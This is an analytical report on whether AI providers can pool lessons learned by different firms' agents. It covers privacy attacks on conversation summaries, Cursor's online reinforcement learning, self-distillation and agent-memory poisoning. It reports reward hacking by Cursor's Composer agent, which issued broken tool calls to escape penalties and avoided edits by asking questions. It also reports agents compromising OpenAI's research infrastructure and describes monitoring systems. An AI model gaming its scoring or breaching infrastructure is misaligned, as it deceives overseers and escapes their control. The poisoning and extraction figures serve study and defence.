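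A more cautious attacker, who named an illness only when a summary clearly revealed it, was always right on Claude but succeeded less often. Even with five known symptoms, the success rate fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Clio's automated privacy check rated none of the 163 summaries that revealed an illness as unacceptable. In a separate test closer to Alder's concerns, the attack extracted secret access keys from 56% of invented programming requests.

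Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical. Outsiders would have to plant conversations before they knew a study's dates or question, and those conversations would then have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. *CLIOPATRA* responds that people involved in an outside study, or their acquaintances, could know its design. The falling success rate supports Anthropic's view that a typical user faces little risk, but it is less reassuring for a firm that a determined rival has targeted.

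Liu and colleagues at Google designed Urania to provide a formal guarantee instead. It works in four steps:

1. A differentially private method finds the centres of groups of similar conversations.
2. The system adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that appear too small.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a prepared list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts.
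4. A language model writes a summary of each group from its most common keywords, without seeing the conversations.

The privacy losses of the first three steps add up to the total ε, and the fourth step adds nothing because it uses only protected results. In the *CLIOPATRA* tests, 15% to 51% of the illnesses the cautious attacker named were correct with Urania at ε = 25, and 58% to 100% at ε = 50, compared with 100% for Clio. Both ε settings are very loose, and the researchers chose them mainly to compare Urania with Clio's privacy check.

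Urania's summaries cover fewer topics than Clio's, even with weak privacy settings. They would also be too vague to help Birch. Several versions use a list of about 200 keywords. The list might include "payments" and "software error", but it is unlikely to include the name of a particular library, let alone the line of code that fixes it.

The privacy guarantee in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) covers one conversation. According to the paper, protecting everything a user contributes would require limiting each user's contributions and tracking the privacy loss at every stage. Protecting a firm with thousands of conversations would require the same measures.

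### Processing in sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. OpenAI's Private Inference uses isolated hardware to answer requests. In principle, the banks could use similar hardware to train a shared model:

1. The hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. This is *remote attestation*.
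2. Alder compares the statement with the program it has agreed to, then sends its records in a form that only that program can decrypt.
3. The program combines the records from all the banks and trains the model.
4. It releases only the finished weights and deletes the records.

The provider's staff would never see a transcript, and the model could learn from complete records without added noise. Lin and colleagues point out that the protection depends on sound hardware, reliable attestation, and how much the program's pattern of memory use reveals.

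*Secure multi-party computation* splits each record into random-looking pieces and gives them to separate servers, so it does not rely on one manufacturer's chip. No server can read the record alone, but the protection fails if the servers' operators combine the pieces.

Both methods protect the records only during processing. A model trained inside a sealed machine could still memorise a client's phone number and reveal it to Birch. To prevent that, the banks would have to add differential privacy, which would make the model less accurate.

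Private information can also escape when an agent copies a fact from a conversation into its memory, then into its instructions and finally into a reusable skill. Lin and colleagues note that keeping conversations on a user's own device doesn't limit what leaks if summaries of them enter a shared library. Systems such as FederatedSkill have this weakness, even though users filter their skills before sharing them. Deleting the original conversation doesn't remove the skills an agent has already derived from it.

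### When the lesson itself is the secret

These methods aim to reveal patterns in a group without revealing its members. That is enough for Ana Ruiz, who has no reason to object if a model learns how payments go missing, as long as nobody can trace what it learned to her. But Alder would lose its advantage over Birch if Birch learned the retry order, even if the source stayed hidden.

The shared model could learn the retry order and pass it to Birch under federated learning, secure aggregation, sealed hardware, or differential privacy that protects only single records.

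Protecting the whole firm could keep the order secret, but only by preventing the model from learning it from Alder. Suppose a model trained without Alder's records would suggest the order in 1% of training runs. With ε = 1 for the whole firm and a negligible δ, adding Alder's records could raise that to at most 2.7%. The same limit would apply to the fix for the payments library. If Alder were the only bank to have found the fix, Birch would almost certainly not get it from the shared model and would do better to read a public bug report.

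The shared model could learn the retry order if 40 of the 200 firms already used it. Birch would then receive it whether or not Alder took part. Firm-level privacy therefore lets common practices spread but suppresses discoveries that only one firm has made, which may be the most valuable to pool.

Hiding which bank a lesson came from also makes it harder to pay that bank what the lesson is worth. The provider knows who took part, so it could still give every participating bank the same discount. But it could not easily measure how much Alder's records had improved the model, so it could not offer more to a bank whose lessons were worth more. The pool in the ten-bank example broke up because of this problem.

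Nor would hiding the records necessarily satisfy competition authorities, as the RealPage case suggests.

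## What AI products already learn from their users

Some companies train directly on what their users do, where their terms allow it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described doing this for two models. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code. Cursor has released new versions of both within hours of collecting the data. Training on users' work therefore doesn't have to take the months that pass between most providers' releases, at least when each piece of work is short.

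### How Tab learns when to suggest nothing

Cursor Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough about the next edit, the editor suggests it, and the user presses the Tab key to accept. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. RL stands for *reinforcement learning*, in which software scores a model's actions and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely.

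Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so Cursor wanted Tab to make a suggestion only when the user was reasonably likely to accept it. Jain gives a simplified example with a threshold of 25%. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected score for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

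A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore scores best by showing the first and withholding the second. Cursor's actual scoring also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it could lead to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Cursor releases the current version, which chooses its suggestions with some randomness.
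2. The editor records which suggestions users accept.
3. For each suggestion, the training software works out how changing each weight would make that suggestion more likely, and multiplies the result by the score.
4. The software averages these results and adjusts the weights, and the next round begins with the new version.

In symbols, the adjustment follows the average of

*R*(*s*, *a*) × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

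where *s* is the code the user is working on, *a* is the suggestion, *R* is the score and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model gave to that suggestion. The symbol ∇ stands for the effect of each weight. Since a rejected suggestion has a negative score, the update makes it less likely and leaves more probability for showing nothing.

The formula works only for suggestions made by the version being trained, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions. This took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. At the average rate, Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time, though not every request produces a suggestion and not every user allows training.

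The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from dropping suggestions that people would have rejected. Tab learned from many users when to interrupt a programmer, but these results do not show that it passed on specific knowledge like the fix for the payments library.

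### Composer and the five-hour cycle

By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to its agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers usually train coding agents in simulated programming environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person who instructs the agent and judges its work is much harder. Training on live use avoids the need to simulate that person.

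Cursor's editor records how users respond to its Composer model, and Cursor condenses billions of tokens of these interactions into scores. It uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its own tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if they show no significant decline in performance. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

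Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the length of the test or the starting rates. They also do not make clear whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of replies had been dissatisfied before, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would leave 6.9%. Either way, live training made the agent somewhat better for its users, but the test does not show how much of the improvement required data from many customers.

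The method would probably not have helped Birch. The scores are noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress, so one programmer's discovery would have little effect. Training on users' reactions could even make the error more likely. Most users respond within an hour of an edit, but the payments library fails only when a connection drops in the middle of a batch. A programmer could keep code without the extra line for weeks before noticing a lost record, and in the meantime training would reward Composer for leaving the line out.

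Composer also found ways to improve its score without doing better work, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases:

- Composer works by issuing commands called tool calls, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then cost it nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
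- Part of the score depended on the edits Composer made. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it lost nothing for code it had not written. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the scoring.

Cursor treats such cases as bug reports about its scoring, and expects real users to expose tricks that a simulated test would reward. But because Cursor pools what it learns so quickly, a flaw that passes its tests may reach everyone who uses the new version within hours.

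Cursor expects longer tasks to produce less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A version that learned only from Alder would keep the bank's methods from reaching Birch, but this kind of training is noisy and one customer supplies far less data for it.

### What privacy mode removes

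Cursor promises in *Privacy and data* that neither it nor the AI companies whose models it offers will train on a user's code when privacy mode is on. Privacy mode is on by default for teams, and an administrator can prevent team members from turning it off. If Alder bought Cursor for its engineers and kept the default, their work would not be used for training.

According to DeleteMe's *cursor ai privacy settings guide*, Cursor may store and train on code, prompts and editor actions when privacy mode is off. The guide's writer allowed training by accident, so users' settings don't always reflect a deliberate choice. Cursor's entry in Slack's *Browse Apps* describes the stored material more narrowly, as "limited usage and code data", and rules out its use for third-party training.

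The formula for training Tab uses the surrounding code, *s*, and the suggestion, *a*, as well as the score, so Cursor could not get around privacy mode by keeping only a record of accepted and rejected suggestions. That record would show how often users were satisfied, but not which suggestions to make more likely. Neither Jain nor Jackson and colleagues discuss how many sessions privacy mode excludes.

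In May 2025, Cursor said half of its users had privacy mode on (Willison, 2025). For these users, Cursor's code search did not store raw code beyond a single request, but it kept disguised file names and embeddings of the code. Researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes recover text from embeddings, so code excluded from training can still leave traces.

Tab's later results suggest that training can succeed even when a large share of users contribute no data. Losing a random half of the data increases the random error in an average by only about 41%, because that error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Cursor could make up the loss by collecting data for twice as long.

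But the missing half is probably not a random sample, because privacy mode is the default for teams. Individual programmers therefore probably influence the models more than professional teams do. Collecting data for longer would not correct this. If banks' engineers rarely contribute, Composer could keep improving on hobby projects and small programs while learning little about payments systems.

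Programmers in privacy mode presumably still benefit from the data of others, since Cursor made the improved Tab model its default.

### GitHub's use of Microsoft employees' data

GitHub tried training on employees' data before it turned to the public's. Its training material had consisted of public data and code samples written for the purpose. In the year before its March 2026 announcement, it began adding data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot. GitHub reports "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple [programming] languages".

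This resembles a test of pooling between companies, because Microsoft's engineers work on Microsoft's code and what the model learned from them could help GitHub's other customers. GitHub concluded that data from a wider range of developers would improve its models for more kinds of work, and it planned to add its own employees' data next.

However, GitHub did not publish the size of the improvement, the languages, the number of employees or the method of comparison. It also did not say whose acceptance rates rose. If they rose among Microsoft's own staff, the model may have learned Microsoft's habits, which would be of little use to Alder. If they rose among outside customers, the result would be much better evidence for pooling.

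Acceptance rates are an ambiguous measure. Tab's rate rose by 28% while the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Copilot also withheld some suggestions. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that it used a small separate model to score each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing when the score was below 15%. A stricter filter of this kind could raise the acceptance rate without making any suggestion better.

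The programme GitHub opened to individual users in April collects accepted code, edits to Copilot's suggestions, comments, file names, the structure of a project and how the user moves around in it. This data could help a model learn how programmers search for a fault as well as how they fix it. But the programme excludes enterprise-owned repositories, so an Alder engineer with a personal Copilot account would expose the bank's code to training only by working on it outside those repositories.

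### How much AI use is closed to training

Privacy mode's 50% share is the only disclosed figure of its kind found for this report. GitHub's announcement gives no opt-out rate for Copilot. OpenAI and Anthropic may have published opt-out rates for their individual plans, or the share of their total use that falls under business terms, but none were found.

Even the Cursor figure combines two different things, since it covers individuals who chose privacy mode as well as teams that received it by default. An estimate for a whole provider would need them separately. Let *b* be the share of use under business terms and *o* the share of individuals' use that is opted out. If no business customer opts in, the share closed to training is

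*b* + (1 − *b*)*o*

With invented values of 40% for *b* and 20% for *o*, 52% of use is closed. With 70% and 40%, 82% is closed. The disclosed figures do not make either pair more likely than the other. Revenue cannot substitute for the missing figures, because free users can supply training data without paying and customers pay different prices for the same amount of use.

A small share of users can also account for a large share of use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at API prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If a few such heavy users opted out, the provider would lose a much larger share of its data than of its users.

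Businesses also use AI differently from consumers. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a study of how people use Claude, found that customers of the company's API used Claude more for coding and office work, while users of its chat product, Claude.ai, used it more for education and writing. In 77% of business uses, the customer largely handed the task over to Claude, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. The API's default of not training on customer data therefore excludes many of the cases in which an AI does a job from start to finish, which are the most likely to contain lessons for other agents.

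### Agents that no customer contract protects

AI developers also use their own models at work. Customers' contracts and trade secrets don't prevent a developer from pooling what its models learn from this internal use, although employees and business partners may have privacy rights over some of the material.

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Working around the clock, that many agents would complete the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour days every day. The real amount may be much smaller because the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, as Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

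Anthropic already uses one software system to check every action before these agents carry it out and another to review the records afterwards. The second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so a useful lesson about a software library would not trigger them. But Anthropic clearly has the access it would need to look for such lessons too.

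OpenAI also has a record of what worked, which would be useful for pooling. It uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, where the outcome can be established. It also counts how often people had to step in, which they did in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A researcher's correction could be a valuable training signal, much like a dissatisfied reply to Composer. OpenAI uses these results to measure progress and does not say whether it also trains on them.

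Neither company has shown that it pools what these agents learn. Anthropic's published figures for its 30,000 agents do not show whether the agents share a memory. In its account of its research staff, OpenAI does not say whether one researcher's agents can read what another's have learned.

Anthropic's study of its staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. According to the study, employees have responded by building tools to monitor agents, having one agent review another's work, and using an agent to sort other agents' requests for attention. These ways of coordinating agents catch mistakes and save time, but none necessarily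 preserves a lesson for the next agent that needs it.

Employees could not collect the lessons by reading everything their agents write. Hochstein reports the study's estimate that an employee in engineering or research, reading 250 words a minute, would need 424 hours to read one week's output from their own agents, more than the 168 hours in a week. Even in legal and policy work, the reading would take 26 hours. A shared memory that relied on employees to find and approve each note would therefore miss most of what the agents learned, even inside one company with no customers to consult.

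The number of code changes per engineer at Anthropic still grew about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. The study also followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents, compared them with 74 who did not, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply. But it measured the effect of using agents at all, and agents can make an engineer faster without learning from one another. To measure the value of pooling, Anthropic would have to give some teams' agents access to other teams' lessons and withhold them from the rest.

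At OpenAI, agents may have reduced the pooling people used to do. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the traffic. Several teams that held open sessions to solve researchers' problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents are good at troubleshooting, which is probably right. But an agent's answer may stay in one researcher's session, where colleagues can't read it as they could in a shared channel. If ten researchers each ask an agent about the same fault, all ten may get help without anyone noticing that the fault needs a permanent repair.

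Developers may also have safety reasons to restrict their own agents. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a computing service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with significant new restrictions. Such controls could make it harder for agents to share lessons.

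## Technical limits that would remain if every customer agreed

Anthropic and OpenAI don't need customers' consent to pool what their own staff's agents learn, but neither has shown that it does so. Contracts may therefore not be the main reason that agents' lessons aren't pooled. Even if Alder, Birch and every other customer gave the provider full permission, it might still be unable to merge what their agents had learned.

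A technical limit supports this explanation only if it stops a lesson learned at Alder from reaching Birch but still lets Alder's own agents use it. If a model cannot learn from a session at all, Alder's agents don't get the lesson either, and the barrier between the banks makes no difference.

### Why weights need more examples than a context does

An agent that reads a warning about the payments library can use it at once, because earlier training on trillions of tokens taught the model how to act on what it reads. Training on the same warning instead adjusts each weight slightly to make those words more likely. Afterwards the model may be better at repeating the warning but no better at recalling it during a repair. The model would learn faster from larger adjustments, but these would disturb weights that other skills depend on.

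*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) cites a generous estimate that a person encounters 1.4 billion tokens of language in ten years. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, more than 10,000 times as many. According to the paper, models adapt far more efficiently within a context than they do in training, though still less efficiently than people.

The products that learn online, such as Cursor Tab, have relied on millions of users to teach them the same thing. One bank's work doesn't provide that repetition, and *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* explains why the provider can't always simulate it. A thousand agents can practise the same programming task in identical copies of the software, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising the same purchase, and nobody can replay a court case.

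However, the gap is much narrower on small tasks with clear answers. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's accuracy when it reads the examples with its accuracy when it trains on them.

| Examples | Read in context | Ordinary training | Training a small adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 70.4% |
| 16 | 89.3% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
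| 32 | 89.6% | 90.5% | 89.8% |

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning often beat reading alone with as few as 10 to 100 examples, so training a model's weights doesn't always need millions of users. Every example in these tests came with a correct answer, though, while Tab learned from people's reactions, which are a noisy guide to quality. Alder's session had a clear outcome but was only one example.

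Where a skill does need many examples, pooling helps supply them. Suppose a model must see 1,000 difficult payment traces to improve, and each of ten banks has 100. The banks have enough traces only if they pool them all. The need for data therefore limits all learning after release, and it limits learning most when customers' data is kept separate. It doesn't explain why the data is separate, but it means that the contracts keeping it separate prevent more learning.

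### Teaching a model what it learned in one session

On-policy self-distillation tries to get more out of each session by using the model as its own teacher. Applied to Monday's repair, it would work like this:

1. The provider keeps the transcript, or a summary of it, as extra context.
2. One copy of the model, the *student*, attempts the original task without that context.
3. Another copy, the *teacher*, reads the extra context and the student's attempt. For each token the student wrote, it calculates how likely it would have been to write that token or any other.
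4. The training software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. After many attempts, the provider releases the student, which no longer needs the transcript.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general formula. In simplified form, training reduces the sum, over every token *t* of the attempt, of

*D*(*q*ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ)

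where *q*ₜ is the teacher's set of probabilities for the next token, *p*ₜ is the student's, and *D* measures the difference between them. A common choice for *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up *q* ln(*q*/*p*) over all the possible tokens.

Suppose the attempt has reached the point where the program should count the records it received. The teacher gives a 90% probability to starting the count and 10% to moving on, while the student gives 10% to starting the count and 90% to moving on. The divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. It is zero wherever the teacher and student agree, so training concentrates on the few places where Monday's experience would have changed what the agent did.

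### Whether self-distillation works

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested whether self-distillation could teach a model about events too recent to be in its training data. They used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. After ordinary training on the articles, the model answered only 9% of questions fully correctly. Fine-tuning on questions and answers raised this to 80%, and self-distillation to 89%, close to the 91% the model achieved when given the right article. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and worked better in larger models, which learn more from their context. The researchers left learning from users' conversations to future work.

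*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to Alder's case. Agents repeatedly attempted 749 software tasks, and the record for each task typically ran to more than 80,000 tokens. When the model could read its record of a task, it solved that task 76.4% of the time, compared with 5.3% without the record. The researchers then trained a single student model on all the records. At each point in a recorded session, a teacher that knew how the session had gone proposed the next step, and the student learned to propose the same step without that knowledge.

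The trained model solved 51.4% of the tasks without any records to read, keeping nearly two-thirds of the benefit. Training directly on the records achieved only 8.0%, and reinforcement learning reached 17.7% with at least 9.6 times as many attempts.

Technically, this is very close to pooling, because the provider could have trained the model in the same way if 749 customers had each supplied one record. But the 51.4% was measured on the tasks that produced the records. It shows that one set of weights can hold hundreds of separate lessons, but it is weaker evidence about whether Birch could use Alder's fix in a different payments program.

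Self-distillation is weakest on discoveries that the model would never have made unaided. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each maths problem in a set 128 times. On-policy self-distillation transferred much of the teacher's knowledge on problems that a model already solved more than 60% of the time, but very little on problems it had never solved. The teacher can only correct what the student writes, so a student that never begins the right solution is never shown how to continue it. Alder's agent needed three hours to find one line of code, which suggests that it would not ordinarily have tried that line.

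Letting the teacher write the whole solution helped with these problems, but it trains the student on situations it would not reach by itself, which can make it forget more. Hao and colleagues therefore had the teacher rewrite only the passage where the student went wrong. This beat the strongest alternative by 2.65% on programming problems and 7.46% on simulated household tasks.

The method can also damage models that reason at length before answering. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied it to five such models in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, using worked solutions to maths problems as the extra context. All five scored 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points lower on later competition problems. The students learned to reconsider less because the teacher, which already had the solution, discouraged words such as "wait" and "maybe" that often mark the point where a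 model reconsiders.

Shenfeld and colleagues found the opposite with a reasoning model on medical questions, where accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%. Their examples contained answers without worked reasoning, which may explain the difference, since Kaur and colleagues also found less harm when the teacher saw only the final answer. A provider that trained on Alder's complete transcript would be closer to the case where Kaur and colleagues found more harm.

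All these weaknesses limit learning after release, and they would affect a model that learned only from Alder's sessions as much as one that learned from every bank's.

### How much earlier skill a model forgets

New training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Developers reduce it by mixing old training data with the new, according to Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn*.

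Self-distillation now causes little loss of earlier skills on average, although some skills decline more than others. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 adapters for a model with seven billion weights. Accuracy on the new task rose by as much as 49.5 points, while the average score on five tests of earlier skills never changed by more than 3.0 points. But in the worst case, the model's score for following detailed instructions fell by 8.3 points. An agent that got better at tracing payments but worse at following instructions from Alder's staff might not be an improvement.

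*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,200 trials on two models and five tasks. For the same amount of learning, models usually forgot less with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning. On most tasks, though, they learned the most with fine-tuning, while their scores on general tests fell by 3 to 21 points. Results depended heavily on the settings. On arithmetic in base nine, which contradicts what the model had already learned, one model gained 42 points and lost only 0.6 on general tests when its teacher changed gradually along with the student.

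Forgetting affects every update, but a provider that pools lessons has many more updates to make. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model three skills in turn, and it kept all three, but a provider might have thousands of customers. If each customer's update lowered the model's score by half a point and the losses added up, a hundred updates would lower it by 50 points. The provider can avoid updating the model one customer at a time by training on everyone's lessons together, as Gou and colleagues did with their 749 tasks.

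Training a shared model does not help where customers' rules conflict. If banks count business days differently, for example, each would still keep its rule in its own notes.

### Learning without changing the weights

These difficulties would matter little if notes and long contexts were enough. Transformer quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects larger versions of today's systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without any new method. The optimistic case in the essay on Patel's site is that if new employees need six months to become productive, an AI might simply keep six months of experience in its context.

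Several models already accept contexts of one to two million tokens, but Llama 3 70B, at 320 kilobytes per token, would need 320 gigabytes of temporary storage for a million-token context. Newer designs can compress this, and notes are much shorter than transcripts. In *Why We Need Continual Learning*, Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026) accept that contexts work well but argue that some kinds of knowledge cannot be put into words, such as the texture that distinguishes a tumour from a harmless mark on a medical scan. They work for a venture capital firm and write partly to promote start-ups in this field, though they acknowledge that the question is still open.

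Who is right about whether notes are enough matters less for the dispute about contracts. If notes are enough, the technology for pooling already exists, and Birch lacks only permission to use Alder's notes. If some skills have to be stored in the weights, Alder's own agents can't keep those skills in notes either.

Pooling adds a volume problem. If 10,000 customers each contributed 1,000 tokens of notes a day, the store would grow by ten million tokens daily, far more than an agent could read. Agents would have to search the store instead, and the largest of the shared-memory experiments had only 100 users.

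### The cost of giving each firm its own weights

A chip has to read a model's weights from memory to produce a token, but it can use the same weights for many customers' requests at once. If it could do 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one weight, it would need about 300 requests in progress to stay busy. Many large models are *sparse*, meaning that each token uses only some of the weights. If each token used one weight in eight, the chip would need eight times as many requests, or about 2,400.

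In his predictions about continual learning, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, a sparse model, runs efficiently only when it is generating more than 2,400 sequences at once. He thinks one person with a private set of weights might use computing power more than 100 times less efficiently. Both figures are rough estimates that would change with the chips and the model.

If Alder ran 300 agents and a third of them were writing at any moment, its private model would handle 100 sequences at a time. By the same simple reasoning, each token could cost up to 24 times as much as on a shared model. A bank with tens of thousands of agents would pay little or nothing extra per token.

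Adapters may avoid most of this cost because customers can share the main model. A square table of weights with 4,096 rows contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of *rank* 16 represents changes to that table as the product of two smaller tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Transformer reports that adapters suit small changes and struggle with large ones. However, Davion and Rui used rank-16 adapters for every run, including the one that gained 49.5 points.

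The cost of separate weights encourages a provider to put every customer on one model, but contracts discourage this. A small bank that refuses to share and cannot afford its own weights may have to rely on notes alone.

### Merging models that have learned separately

The provider might also let each bank's copy learn for a while and then combine the copies. The difficulty of combining them is the technical limit that most directly affects pooling, though Patel expects developers to overcome it in time.

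Developers already do something similar on a smaller scale. Davion and Rui describe recent systems from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and NVIDIA in which the developer trains a specialist model for each field, then distills the specialists' skills into one model. The researchers also compared the directions in which their own adapters had moved the weights. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), adapters trained on different datasets averaged 0.034, so their changes barely reinforce or cancel one another. This is encouraging for merging, but the researchers did not try to merge the adapters. Combining a few specialists is also much easier than combining thousands of customers' models.

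If every customer consented, the provider could collect their sessions and train one model on them, as Gou and colleagues did, instead of merging separate models. Merging is necessary mainly when customers will share what their models have learned but not their records, so the difficulty of merging comes partly from the institutional limits.

### One bad contributor

Pooling also exposes every customer to *poisoning*, in which a rival or a criminal deliberately contributes a harmful lesson, such as one that makes every bank's payments program less secure.

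Experiments on agents' memories suggest that a harmful note is easy to plant and often works:

- In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents with no defences saved a malicious entry in 98% of tests on average. Once they had retrieved it, they acted on it about 60% of the time.
- In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a memory system retrieved poisoned entries for 90% to 95% of requests on related subjects but only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. On related subjects, the retrieved entry influenced between 42% and 85% of responses, depending on the model.
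- *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that poison reached later tasks in all five memory systems tested, though to very different degrees. Agents also wrote new entries that carried the malicious aim further, so deleting the original might not be enough.

These figures measure how a bad note affects an agent that reads it, not how widely the note spreads between companies. They do suggest that the danger is greatest among customers who do similar work, because their agents would look up the same subjects.

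A large pool has some protection against poisoning. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), attackers trying to plant an entry in the memory of a GPT-4o-mini agent always succeeded when the memory was empty, but only 25% of the time when it already held correct entries on the subject. A well-stocked pool might therefore be harder to poison than the nearly empty memory of a bank that has just started using agents.

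Poisoned weights would be harder to repair than poisoned notes. Aubakirova and Bornstein point out that no known operation removes a single lesson from a model. The provider would have to return to an earlier version and lose every good lesson learned since. A model that changes daily is also hard to test, because each update could invalidate the previous day's safety checks. This testing problem would arise even if only one customer's sessions changed the weights.

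Poisoning is a serious alternative to contracts as an explanation for the lack of pooling, and the need to review contributions kept Mozilla.ai's public commons closed to outside writers at launch. But it does not fit the way AI companies choose their training data. Several providers train by default on personal accounts, which anyone can open, often under a false name. They leave out data from banks, which have signed contracts, known addresses and reputations to lose. If poisoning were the main obstacle, providers would have more reason to trust the banks' data than data from personal accounts.
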